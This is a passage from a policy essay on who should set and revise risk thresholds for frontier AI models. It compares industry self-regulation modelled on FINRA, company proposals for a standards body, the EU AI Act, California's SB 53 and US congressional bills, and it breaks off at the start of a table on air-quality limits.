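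Thomas first proposed an AI version of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, in April. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that more than 3,000 brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade. Their fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors, who must have a current or recent association with one.

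The model appeals to people in AI because a private body can pay market salaries and change its rules quickly. At FINRA, a minor rule change takes effect as soon as it is public, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. In April, Thomas wanted to treat updates to AI testing benchmarks the same way. That would help a board keep up as tests become saturated, but action limits are numbers attached to benchmarks, and even a small change can loosen them. In the earlier example, raising the limit from 43.4 to 44.9 doubled the tolerated chance of a miss. The fast track would be safer if it excluded any change that would let an AI model pass when it would have failed under the old limit.

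### From Google's plan to the Standards Authority

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea, proposing a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but the paper does not give the proportions. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, initially defined as one whose training took 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A government standards agency or the FARO would later replace that threshold with a test of capability.

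Under Google's AI governance plan, each developer would keep publishing its own risk thresholds until common standards exist, and could hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed them. The developer could respond to findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. These terms would protect trade secrets and might get faults fixed sooner. They would also let a developer choose its auditor and see the criticism before anyone else, while the public might never see it. Google's own summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as "voluntary". Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the broader criticism that Google is helping to define which problems count as AI problems.

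In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar plan in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body with federal oversight and funding that would "likely mostly come from industry". Developers would share models with it for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. The body would choose the benchmarks that define a "Frontier-class" model and update its evaluations perhaps every quarter. It would at first consult developers about the tests and later write secret tests of its own.

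Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent, and he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency that could block unsafe models, like the one that regulates American aviation. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticised Hassabis's plan for being voluntary and called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one.

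The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator but stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

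Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that the three companies were going ahead with a safety body without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers remained unclear. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

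Experts without conflicts of interest are hard to find. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Barnes would be advising a body that certifies organisations like METR. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, one of the companies the authority would set standards for. Both candidates know a great deal about testing AI, but a strict ban on such ties would exclude them. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

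| Proposal | Who pays | Board | Who decides which models are frontier models | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Industry | Independent and industry members; no ratio given | A standards agency or the body itself | Supervises, with an ultimate veto |
| Hassabis | Mostly industry | Independent majority | The body itself | Oversees |
| Thomas | A levy on computing providers | Independent majority of two or three seats | The supervising agency | Approves the rules and the budget |
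| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Not announced | The body itself | None planned |

### Thomas's design

Thomas's July article makes the most detailed proposal for limiting industry influence. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove a member. Thomas relies so heavily on the board because *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision, lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A government supervisor would therefore have political interests of its own, and Thomas wants governors who can resist those as well as the industry's.

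Member developers would elect the industry governors. In April, Thomas proposed a seat for every company, but later came to think this would make the board too large and make it easier for one company to push rules in its own favour. Thomas would still allow each founding company a seat for a transitional period if it were politically necessary.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor, who would then need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. The supervisor could veto a candidate who won both votes. Thomas argues that this is the most reliable way to get independent governors whom the industry respects. But it also gives the industry a veto over the people who are supposed to check it. On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, three industry governors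 could block any candidate, and a known critic of the companies would probably never get a seat.

The governors would approve rules and settle disputes, while full-time staff would draft the rules and examine the companies. Hassabis imagines a board that includes winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thomas prefers people with judgement and experience of adversarial oversight, more like activist investors than eminent academics. This would make it much easier to find governors without ties to developers, but the conflict of interest would shift to the technical committees, where employees on loan from developers would help draft the rules.

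The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Users who ran foreign or openly available models on American infrastructure would also contribute. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. A hypothetical levy of 0.1% on $500 billion of computing would raise $500 million a year. A developer that resented a decision could reduce its contribution only by using less computing. The levy is therefore a stronger form of pooled funding than voluntary fees, although a company such as Google, which both develops models and sells computing, would still pay a large amount.

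Thomas would have the supervising government agency set the membership threshold, initially at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic steps, and later replace it with a test of capability. The self-regulator could only advise. Membership determines who pays to comply and who votes on the rules, so existing members would gain from setting the threshold to suit themselves. For example, they could set it low enough to burden a small competitor, or choose a measure that leaves a rival without a vote.

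The same reasoning applies to risk thresholds, perhaps more strongly. Members disagree about where to draw the membership line because each wants to handicap different rivals, which offers some protection. A looser risk threshold, however, could save all of them money. Thomas would let the self-regulator write such rules but require the supervisor to approve them. The supervisor could also demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate.

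### Who pays, and who picks the reviewer

Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the companies that pay credit-rating agencies. A company selling a bond pays an agency to judge how likely the company is to repay, and can go to another agency if it expects a better rating there. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. This was partly because the agencies misjudged how far house prices could fall across the whole country, but competing for the sellers' business also left them little reason to look for flaws in their methods.

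A brokerage firm pays FINRA, its regulator, but can't switch to a more lenient one. The six AI companies that have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 can choose their own, which makes those auditors much closer to rating agencies. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump's prediction that the companies would be "policing each other", but so far each has promised only to hire its own auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. If another body assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, the companies could still pay for the audits without choosing who did them.

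Nguyen and colleagues would separate the money further. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. The companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This division suits threshold revisions because it keeps industry money away from the choice of how much risk to tolerate. Its weakness is that someone outside the industry has to fund that choice. Thomas regards money from Congress as unstable, and a charitable foundation may hold published positions on AI risk that are as firm as any researcher's.

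Accounting offers a precedent for keeping an industry's money while reducing its control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how accountants' professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as "a club" for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless that changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began to be paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had the power to veto appointments, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. This suggests that outsiders came to trust a body with industry origins, though it doesn't prove that the standards are good. That trust came after the SEC, which could withhold recognition, had insisted on reform,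 and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no such regulator above it.

### How FINRA has performed

FINRA's public majority may protect less than it seems to. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' interests shift over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. On a board of 12 public and 10 industry governors, one public governor who regularly sided with the industry would produce a tied vote, and two would give the industry a majority. Thomas's margin of two or three seats is just as thin. Governors could declare their interests every year instead of only on appointment, and a public member who developed a connection to the industry could then lose the seat.

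Critics of FINRA's work mostly complain that it is too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who has said that some large firms find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also has the power to label a high-risk firm "restricted". It labelled no firms in the first year, while a study by SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that SLCG thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has an interest too, but that doesn't easily explain why FINRA labelled none.

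Thomas replies that scandals have led to reforms. After a price-fixing scandal in 1994, the SEC required more varied boards with seats for the public, and after Bernard Madoff's fraud FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and judged that its advantages in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh its weaknesses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues however that self-regulation kept falling short and that Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC much more control. As a result, it says, the industry's regulator gradually came to resemble the federal agency it was meant to replace.

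None of this evidence compares FINRA with a government regulator doing the same job, so it can't show which would have been more lenient. But the important reforms came after something had gone wrong. That is tolerable when the harm is a lost investment. Thomas argues for regulating AI in advance because some of its harms would be irreversible, which makes it risky to rely on scandals to correct the design.

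### New entrants and antitrust law

An industry body can also favour its existing members over newcomers. Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than in stockbroking, because compliance costs little compared with the billions of dollars spent on computing for a frontier model. The supervisor and the public could also object to unfair rules before they took effect. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics whose models are not at the frontier, and thinks companies would value the prestige of being tested.

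These replies work less well for developers who release their models openly. 李 reports that some people familiar with the Standards Authority worry it will exclude open-source developers from setting the standards. Its founders don't expect to assess Meta or many of those developers in the first round, but could assess them once their models are capable enough, under criteria the authority would write. In Thomas's design, companies that deploy open models have no vote either, but the government supervisor, rather than their competitors, writes their rules. The Cato Institute also wants a public body, CAISI, to define the capability thresholds, although the institute would leave much of the testing to several competing private organisations.

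Companies that agree on common limits may also break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict output together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

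The suit concerns public statements, not a standards body, and a court may reject it. It still gives companies a reason to be careful about a shared threshold that would hold back all their models, and even more careful about Hassabis's suggestion that the body could coordinate a slowdown. FINRA can coordinate rules among rival firms because Congress wrote self-regulation into law. Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar exception for AI and that, in the meantime, the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can exempt participants from antitrust liability. The Standards Authority, as its founders planned it in September, would have neither protection. By going ahead without the government, the three companies would avoid government supervision but might also lose the legal protection that comes with it.

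## What authority a board can hold over thresholds

A review board's effect on a threshold depends on what happens when it disagrees with whoever makes the decision, so even a board free of industry ties may have no effect.

Under *private advice*, the board gives its opinion and the decider is free to ignore it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this role when the company revises its thresholds. If leadership rejects the group's recommendation, the company doesn't have to disclose the disagreement.

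Under *published advice with a duty to answer*, the decider still makes the final decision but must explain it publicly. American air-quality law imposes this kind of duty on the Environmental Protection Agency. The duty has little effect if a developer can simply reply that it "considered" the advice, and more if the developer must answer each objection before the change takes effect.

A board with a *veto* can block a change to a threshold, so a disagreement leaves the old threshold in place. This protects against loosening, but a board with only a veto can't tighten a threshold that is already too loose.

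If the board has the *power to set the threshold*, its number takes effect. The developer can comply, appeal or lobby for a change to the board's mandate.

In a hypothetical case, the action limit on a test is 43.4. The developer wants to raise it to 46, but the board has evidence that it should fall to 40.

| Board's authority | Limit after the disagreement | Model scoring 45 | Model scoring 42 |
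|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | 46 | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| Published advice with a duty to answer | 46, with public reasons | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| Veto | 43.4 | Safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| Power to set the threshold | 40 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

Publication does not change the limit here, although a developer might never propose 46 if it expected to defend that number in public. The model scoring 42 gets safeguards only if the board can start a revision itself. The rule for missed deadlines also matters, because an understaffed board will approve nearly everything if its silence counts as consent and will block good corrections if its silence counts as refusal.

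Some bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can stop an individual model but cannot change the thresholds, so the same thresholds apply to the next model.

### The European Union's compute threshold and scientific panel

The European Union has the most developed legal procedure for changing a threshold. Article 51 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains the compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must amend this figure when technical progress, such as more efficient algorithms or hardware, makes this necessary. It does so through a *delegated act*, a law the Commission adopts itself within limits set by the EU's legislators. Under Article 97, either the elected European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act within three months and can extend that period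 by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

A provider whose model exceeds the figure can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk.

Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement. The panel has up to 60 members, whom the Commission chooses through an open call for renewable two-year terms. Members need current technical expertise and must be independent of AI providers. Each publishes a declaration of interests, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must manage any conflicts. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone. The panel is also large enough that several members could withdraw from a case and leave plenty of others, unlike a board of seven. The panel's weak point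 is that its members serve short terms and need the Commission to renew them.

The panel's main formal power is the *qualified alert*. Under Article 90, it can send one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it must give reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model or designate it as having systemic risk, but the Act doesn't require it to do any of these or to explain publicly why it ignored an alert. An alert can lead to more scrutiny of a model but can't release its provider from any duties. This limit is sensible as long as test results that suggest a model is safe are the least trustworthy.

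The panel has less formal say over the threshold than over individual models. It advises on which models pose systemic risk and helps develop benchmarks. But before amending the threshold, the Commission must consult experts named by the member states, while consulting the panel is optional.

The compute threshold determines which developers have extra duties, not how dangerous their models may be. To limit that danger, the EU relies largely on the code of practice that developers sign. Signatories are expected to justify their criteria for acceptable risk but have wide discretion over what counts as a justification, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It could use these powers against a developer that had loosened a risk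 threshold too far, but the developer would still have written the threshold.

### California's yearly review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to explain changes to their frameworks and the state to review some of the act's definitions. The act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic steps and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

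The department must consider federal and international thresholds and comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether outsiders can verify the answer, and whether a simpler definition would be enough. These criteria favour thresholds based on compute over those based on capability, because a developer knows in advance how much computing it will buy but not what the model will be able to do.

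The recommendations go to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. It has no duty to reply, and the old definitions stay if it does nothing. The department therefore has less authority than a body whose published advice must be answered. The definitions it reviews also don't include "catastrophic risk", which the act defines by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage. The review can recommend changes to who the law covers, but not to the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic.

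In California, too, developers write the risk thresholds. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the act lets companies design their own risk practices and government bodies verify their claims. They defend this as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since regulating too early may entrench bad policy and regulating too late may leave people exposed. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, and California is already planning to go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards on 18 November.

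### A classified threshold in Washington

The American government already sets one capability threshold, but the public doesn't know what it is. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The government asks participating developers for access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

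Publishing a test could help attackers or let developers train their models to get a particular score. But secrecy means that if the director raised the threshold, people outside the process would not learn of it or know whether better measurement had justified the change. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

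The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards as third parties. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would probably catch technical errors that the NSA had missed. But they would be less able to resist a politically motivated change, because they depend on the government for work.

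### Bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much control over thresholds they would take from developers.

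The FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most authority over thresholds. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan were among those who proposed the original bill on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would have overridden state law in three areas, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

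The July bill would require each very large developer to retain a private verifier, licensed by the government, that could see unredacted material at any time. A verifier that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The verifier's regular job would be to assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

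Unless the government sets a probability limit, the word "acceptable" lets the verifier, a private firm hired by the developer, decide how much risk the public must tolerate. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose one verifier would accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such an incident and another would accept 1 in 100,000. Both could apply the definition faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

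An earlier draft would have let the government revoke a verifier's licence for material failures of independence or for using obsolete methods, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Rep. Trahan's office. The second ground would have given verifiers a reason to replace saturated tests, provided that someone in government could recognise an obsolete test.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the government a veto over models, and how strict it was would depend on the approval criteria. If the approving agency wrote those criteria itself, it would in effect be setting the thresholds.

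The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would be hard to enforce with current measurements. METR's range for Anthropic was so wide that a company accused of exceeding a limit of 2 could find a reasonable analysis that put it below 2.

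### Proposals for risk levels that governments would set

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal published in November 2026, would make government responsible for setting the risk bands. It calls for a common hazard scale modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The national standards agency, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would jointly set the hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners inside the companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

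With a shared scale, small differences in wording would no longer put the same model in different bands at different companies. The examiners could also check compliance with a standard that the company hadn't written. The agencies would have only six months to publish the scale, however, and the framework contains no procedure for revising it. Six months might be enough to write a usable first version for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but for loss of control, the agencies would be drawing lines between levels that nobody can yet measure reliably.

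The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar objection to another federal plan in June. It noted that loss of control, self-improvement and even weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and that the plan would have the government develop these methods later with the firms being measured, which it expected to take several years. It worried most that Congress would override state laws before the federal system could function, leaving a gap.

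*Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explicitly allows for revision. Under its proposal, the federal government would set binding standards and develop them in cycles, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts. Government examiners would check compliance. Private verifiers would join them only once the market of verifiers was robust enough to resist capture by the companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have used private verifiers from the start.

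Britain has no law of this kind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). The first is that Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The committee concluded that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and that researchers and industry should inform those decisions.

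The committee also said that the AI Security Institute tests models through companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's. The institute's role is advisory. The committee wants the government to have legal powers to see models and to restrict or halt their deployment.

Giving the institute those powers might make it less useful. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that the testing institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. Companies might share less with testers who could punish them. The think tank also recommends delegating thresholds to competent authorities instead of setting them in primary legislation, since Parliament can't rewrite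 a law every time a test improves.

| Arrangement | What the threshold concerns | Role of experts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Which models pose systemic risk, by compute | The panel advises and sends alerts about models | The Commission; Parliament or the Council can block |
| California's SB 53 | Which models and developers the law covers | A state department recommends changes every year | The Legislature |
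| Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattack capability, classified | No formal role for outsiders | The NSA director |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | "Acceptable" catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers judge each developer | Developers write their frameworks; the government can intervene |
| Common hazard scale | Hazard levels and their safeguards | Agency experts draft the levels | The agencies |
| UK committee's principle | Acceptable risk | Researchers and industry inform | Government, accountable to Parliament |

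The laws in force in Europe and California have a public procedure for changing who is covered, but they let developers set the limits on risk. The proposals that would have government set those limits contain little or nothing about how to revise them.

### An argument for dividing the authority

These arrangements all have to combine technical judgement with public authority, and there is a case for splitting the decision between the two. The argument has four premises:

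1. Thresholds need revision, because tests improve and go out of date.
2. Developers have a stake in the result.
3. Whether a revision reflects better measurement is a question for people who understand the tests.
4. How much risk to tolerate is a value judgement, which should fall to someone the public can hold to account.

If all four are true, experts should decide corrections and accountable authorities should decide relaxations, with the developer supplying evidence to both.

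The need for revision is the easiest premise to support, because leaving a threshold alone can change the risk it tolerates. This holds even if, as critics can argue, a threshold is a promise that loses its value when the company can keep amending it. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress. Two years after a law sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training steps, a model trained with just under that number will be as capable as one that would have needed almost 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> when the law was passed, yet the law will not cover it. A body that can only veto changes could do nothing about this, so somebody other than the developer needs the power to start a revision.

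Developers also have a clear stake in the thresholds, and some accept that they should not have the final say. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that governments draw on industry expertise while "retaining authority over requirements, oversight, and consequential decisions". A coalition letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026) and other groups calls more bluntly for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcome Google's disclosure that one of its models had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and might soon reach the threshold itself, but they find it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

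Governments have stakes as well. According to the hazard-scale proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to find it safe. A developer shouldn't have the last word because it has a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't mean a government department will be impartial.

### Values inside the tests

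Designing a test requires value judgements, which is a problem for the premise that measurement belongs to experts. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a task during a capability test, the testers can't tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted such refusals as successes because it judged that missing a capability would be worse than overestimating one.

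The way testers count refusals can decide a model's band. Suppose testers set 100 dangerous tasks, and a model completes 40, fails 25 and refuses 35. If refusals count as failures, the model scores 40 and falls below an action limit of 43.4. It scores 75 if they count as successes, and about 62 if they are left out. If a panel switched from OpenAI's method to counting refusals as failures, the model would lose its safeguards, even though the panel could call the change a technical refinement.

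Martino Lena argues that more research won't remove the problem, because better methods can't establish what "harmful" means or when testing has gone far enough. The proposed remedy is for the EU's AI Office to keep a public list of the steps at which such choices arise. Developers would have to say what they chose at each step and why, though the Office would not tell them what to choose. Outsiders could then compare developers and contest their choices, but it would still be unclear who should settle those disputes.

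The accountable authority could set general rules, such as counting ambiguous results as signs of capability, and leave the experts to apply them. But a test can involve dozens of such choices, and the authority can't foresee them all. If the experts take the cautious option every time, the effects add up, and a limit designed to miss 5% of models at the threshold may restrict many harmless ones.

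It would be more practical for experts to report the score under each reasonable method and refer the choice of method to the authority only when it changes the band. If the model in the example had completed 60 tasks, it would have been above the limit under every method, and nobody would have needed to rule on refusals. With 40 completed tasks, the method determines the outcome, so the authority should choose it. The objection about values therefore reduces the number of questions that experts can settle alone, but some remain. For example, whether a test's standard error is 10 or 4 doesn't depend on how anyone weighs deaths against blocked research.

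Experts have much less to decide on loss of control. If Cotra is right that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems would undermine human control, a panel's verdict that a test has improved would be largely guesswork. An authority should therefore treat almost any loosening of a loss-of-control threshold as a relaxation of the standard rather than a result of better testing.

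### Governments that remove or ignore their experts

The premise about accountability has wide support. Koessler and colleagues, the British committee and Microsoft all assign decisions about how much risk to tolerate, or the most consequential ones, to government. But being part of a government doesn't make a body accountable. Voters can't object to a relaxation of the NSA's classified threshold if they never hear about it. Where secrecy is unavoidable, a committee of legislators could at least review the changes in private.

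Accountability also stops at national borders. The British committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and that models are hard to control once openly released. A threshold approved by Parliament would protect people in Britain only as far as foreign developers followed it, and British voters have no say over the risks that the American and Chinese governments accept.

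A government can also pressure the experts who are meant to inform it. In November, officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence, though it may have been meant only to improve coordination. Even without being given an order, an adviser who reports to a political office can learn which answers it would welcome.

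A government that controls the experts can disguise a looser limit as a correction by getting them to certify that measurement has improved. Ignoring the experts is less harmful if their advice is public, since everyone can then see that the government chose to accept more risk. In Europe, for instance, requiring the Commission to publish each qualified alert from the panel and its own reply, with confidential details removed, would make the panel harder to ignore. Longer, non-renewable terms would give panel members less reason to please whoever appoints them.

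Because of these weaknesses, the experts need protection from the authority as well as from the developers. That doesn't mean experts should decide how much risk to tolerate, since voters would have no way to replace a panel of virologists that tolerated too much.

### Who decides what counts as a correction

The argument is incomplete because it depends on someone being able to tell a correction from a relaxation. Whoever classifies a change controls which body decides on it. Developers would have a reason to call every change a correction, and so might a government that wanted to help them.

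The board is the best candidate to judge whether a threshold change is a correction or a relaxation, partly because it has to examine the evidence anyway. It should treat a change as a relaxation unless the evidence shows otherwise. Under that rule, Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" from its automated-research threshold would have gone to an accountable authority. However, some real corrections will also have to wait for a political decision, and until then safeguards will restrict some harmless models.

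Many revisions combine a change in measurement with a change in tolerated risk, but the board can sometimes separate them. Suppose a developer wants to raise an action limit from 33.6 to 44.9. A more precise test justifies a limit of 43.4, and the last 1.5 points come from doubling the tolerated chance of a miss. The board could approve the rise to 43.4 and send the remaining 1.5 points to the authority.

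The board should have a different degree of authority over each kind of change. It should be able to veto any loosening that a developer presents as a correction. It should also be able to lower an action limit itself when it finds that a test understates what models can do, because the authority can later reverse a needless restriction, unlike a catastrophe. For a change presented as a relaxation, the board should publish advice that the authority has to answer.

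At the end of 2026, most developers have no public authority to which a board could refer a proposal to relax their risk thresholds. The public would have to rely on the company's own decision, even though the company has the largest stake in it. Until such an authority exists, a voluntary board's veto should probably cover relaxations too. That would give unelected people some power over a value judgement, but only to hold a company to a level of risk it had already chosen and published.

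## What older safety boards show

Expert boards have reviewed air-pollution limits, nuclear reactors and drug trials for decades. None of the three boards described here can overrule the body it advises, yet their advice has often changed decisions. Officials who wanted different advice have also changed the boards.

### The Clean Air committee's seats and powers

Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977 to review the national air-quality limits that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets. According to a call for nominations from EPA (2025), the committee has seven seats and must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of state air agencies. After the public has had 21 days to comment on the candidates, the EPA Administrator appoints members for two or three years. Before each new review, EPA staff check for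 financial conflicts and for anything that would make a member appear partial. Members declare their finances on a confidential form, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

The committee must review the limits and recommend any changes every five years, about a year before the Administrator's deadline. The Administrator makes the final decision but must explain any important departure from the advice. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes these duties in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), its ruling on the latest limit for fine particles.

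The Clean Air Act requires limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the EPA Administrator may not weigh the cost of meeting them. The agency can consider practical difficulties later, when it enforces a limit. The formula for an AI action limit, by contrast, counts the harm of needless restrictions from the start. Excluding cost from air quality limits makes it harder for an Administrator to pass off a concession to industry as a scientific judgement. The Administrator must still make a value judgement about how much harm to allow, because fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero.

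### From 15 to 12 to 9

Fine particles are specks up to 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. The annual limit, in micrograms per cubic metre, applies to the mean of a place's yearly averages over three years.

| Year of decision | Annual limit | Committee's advice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
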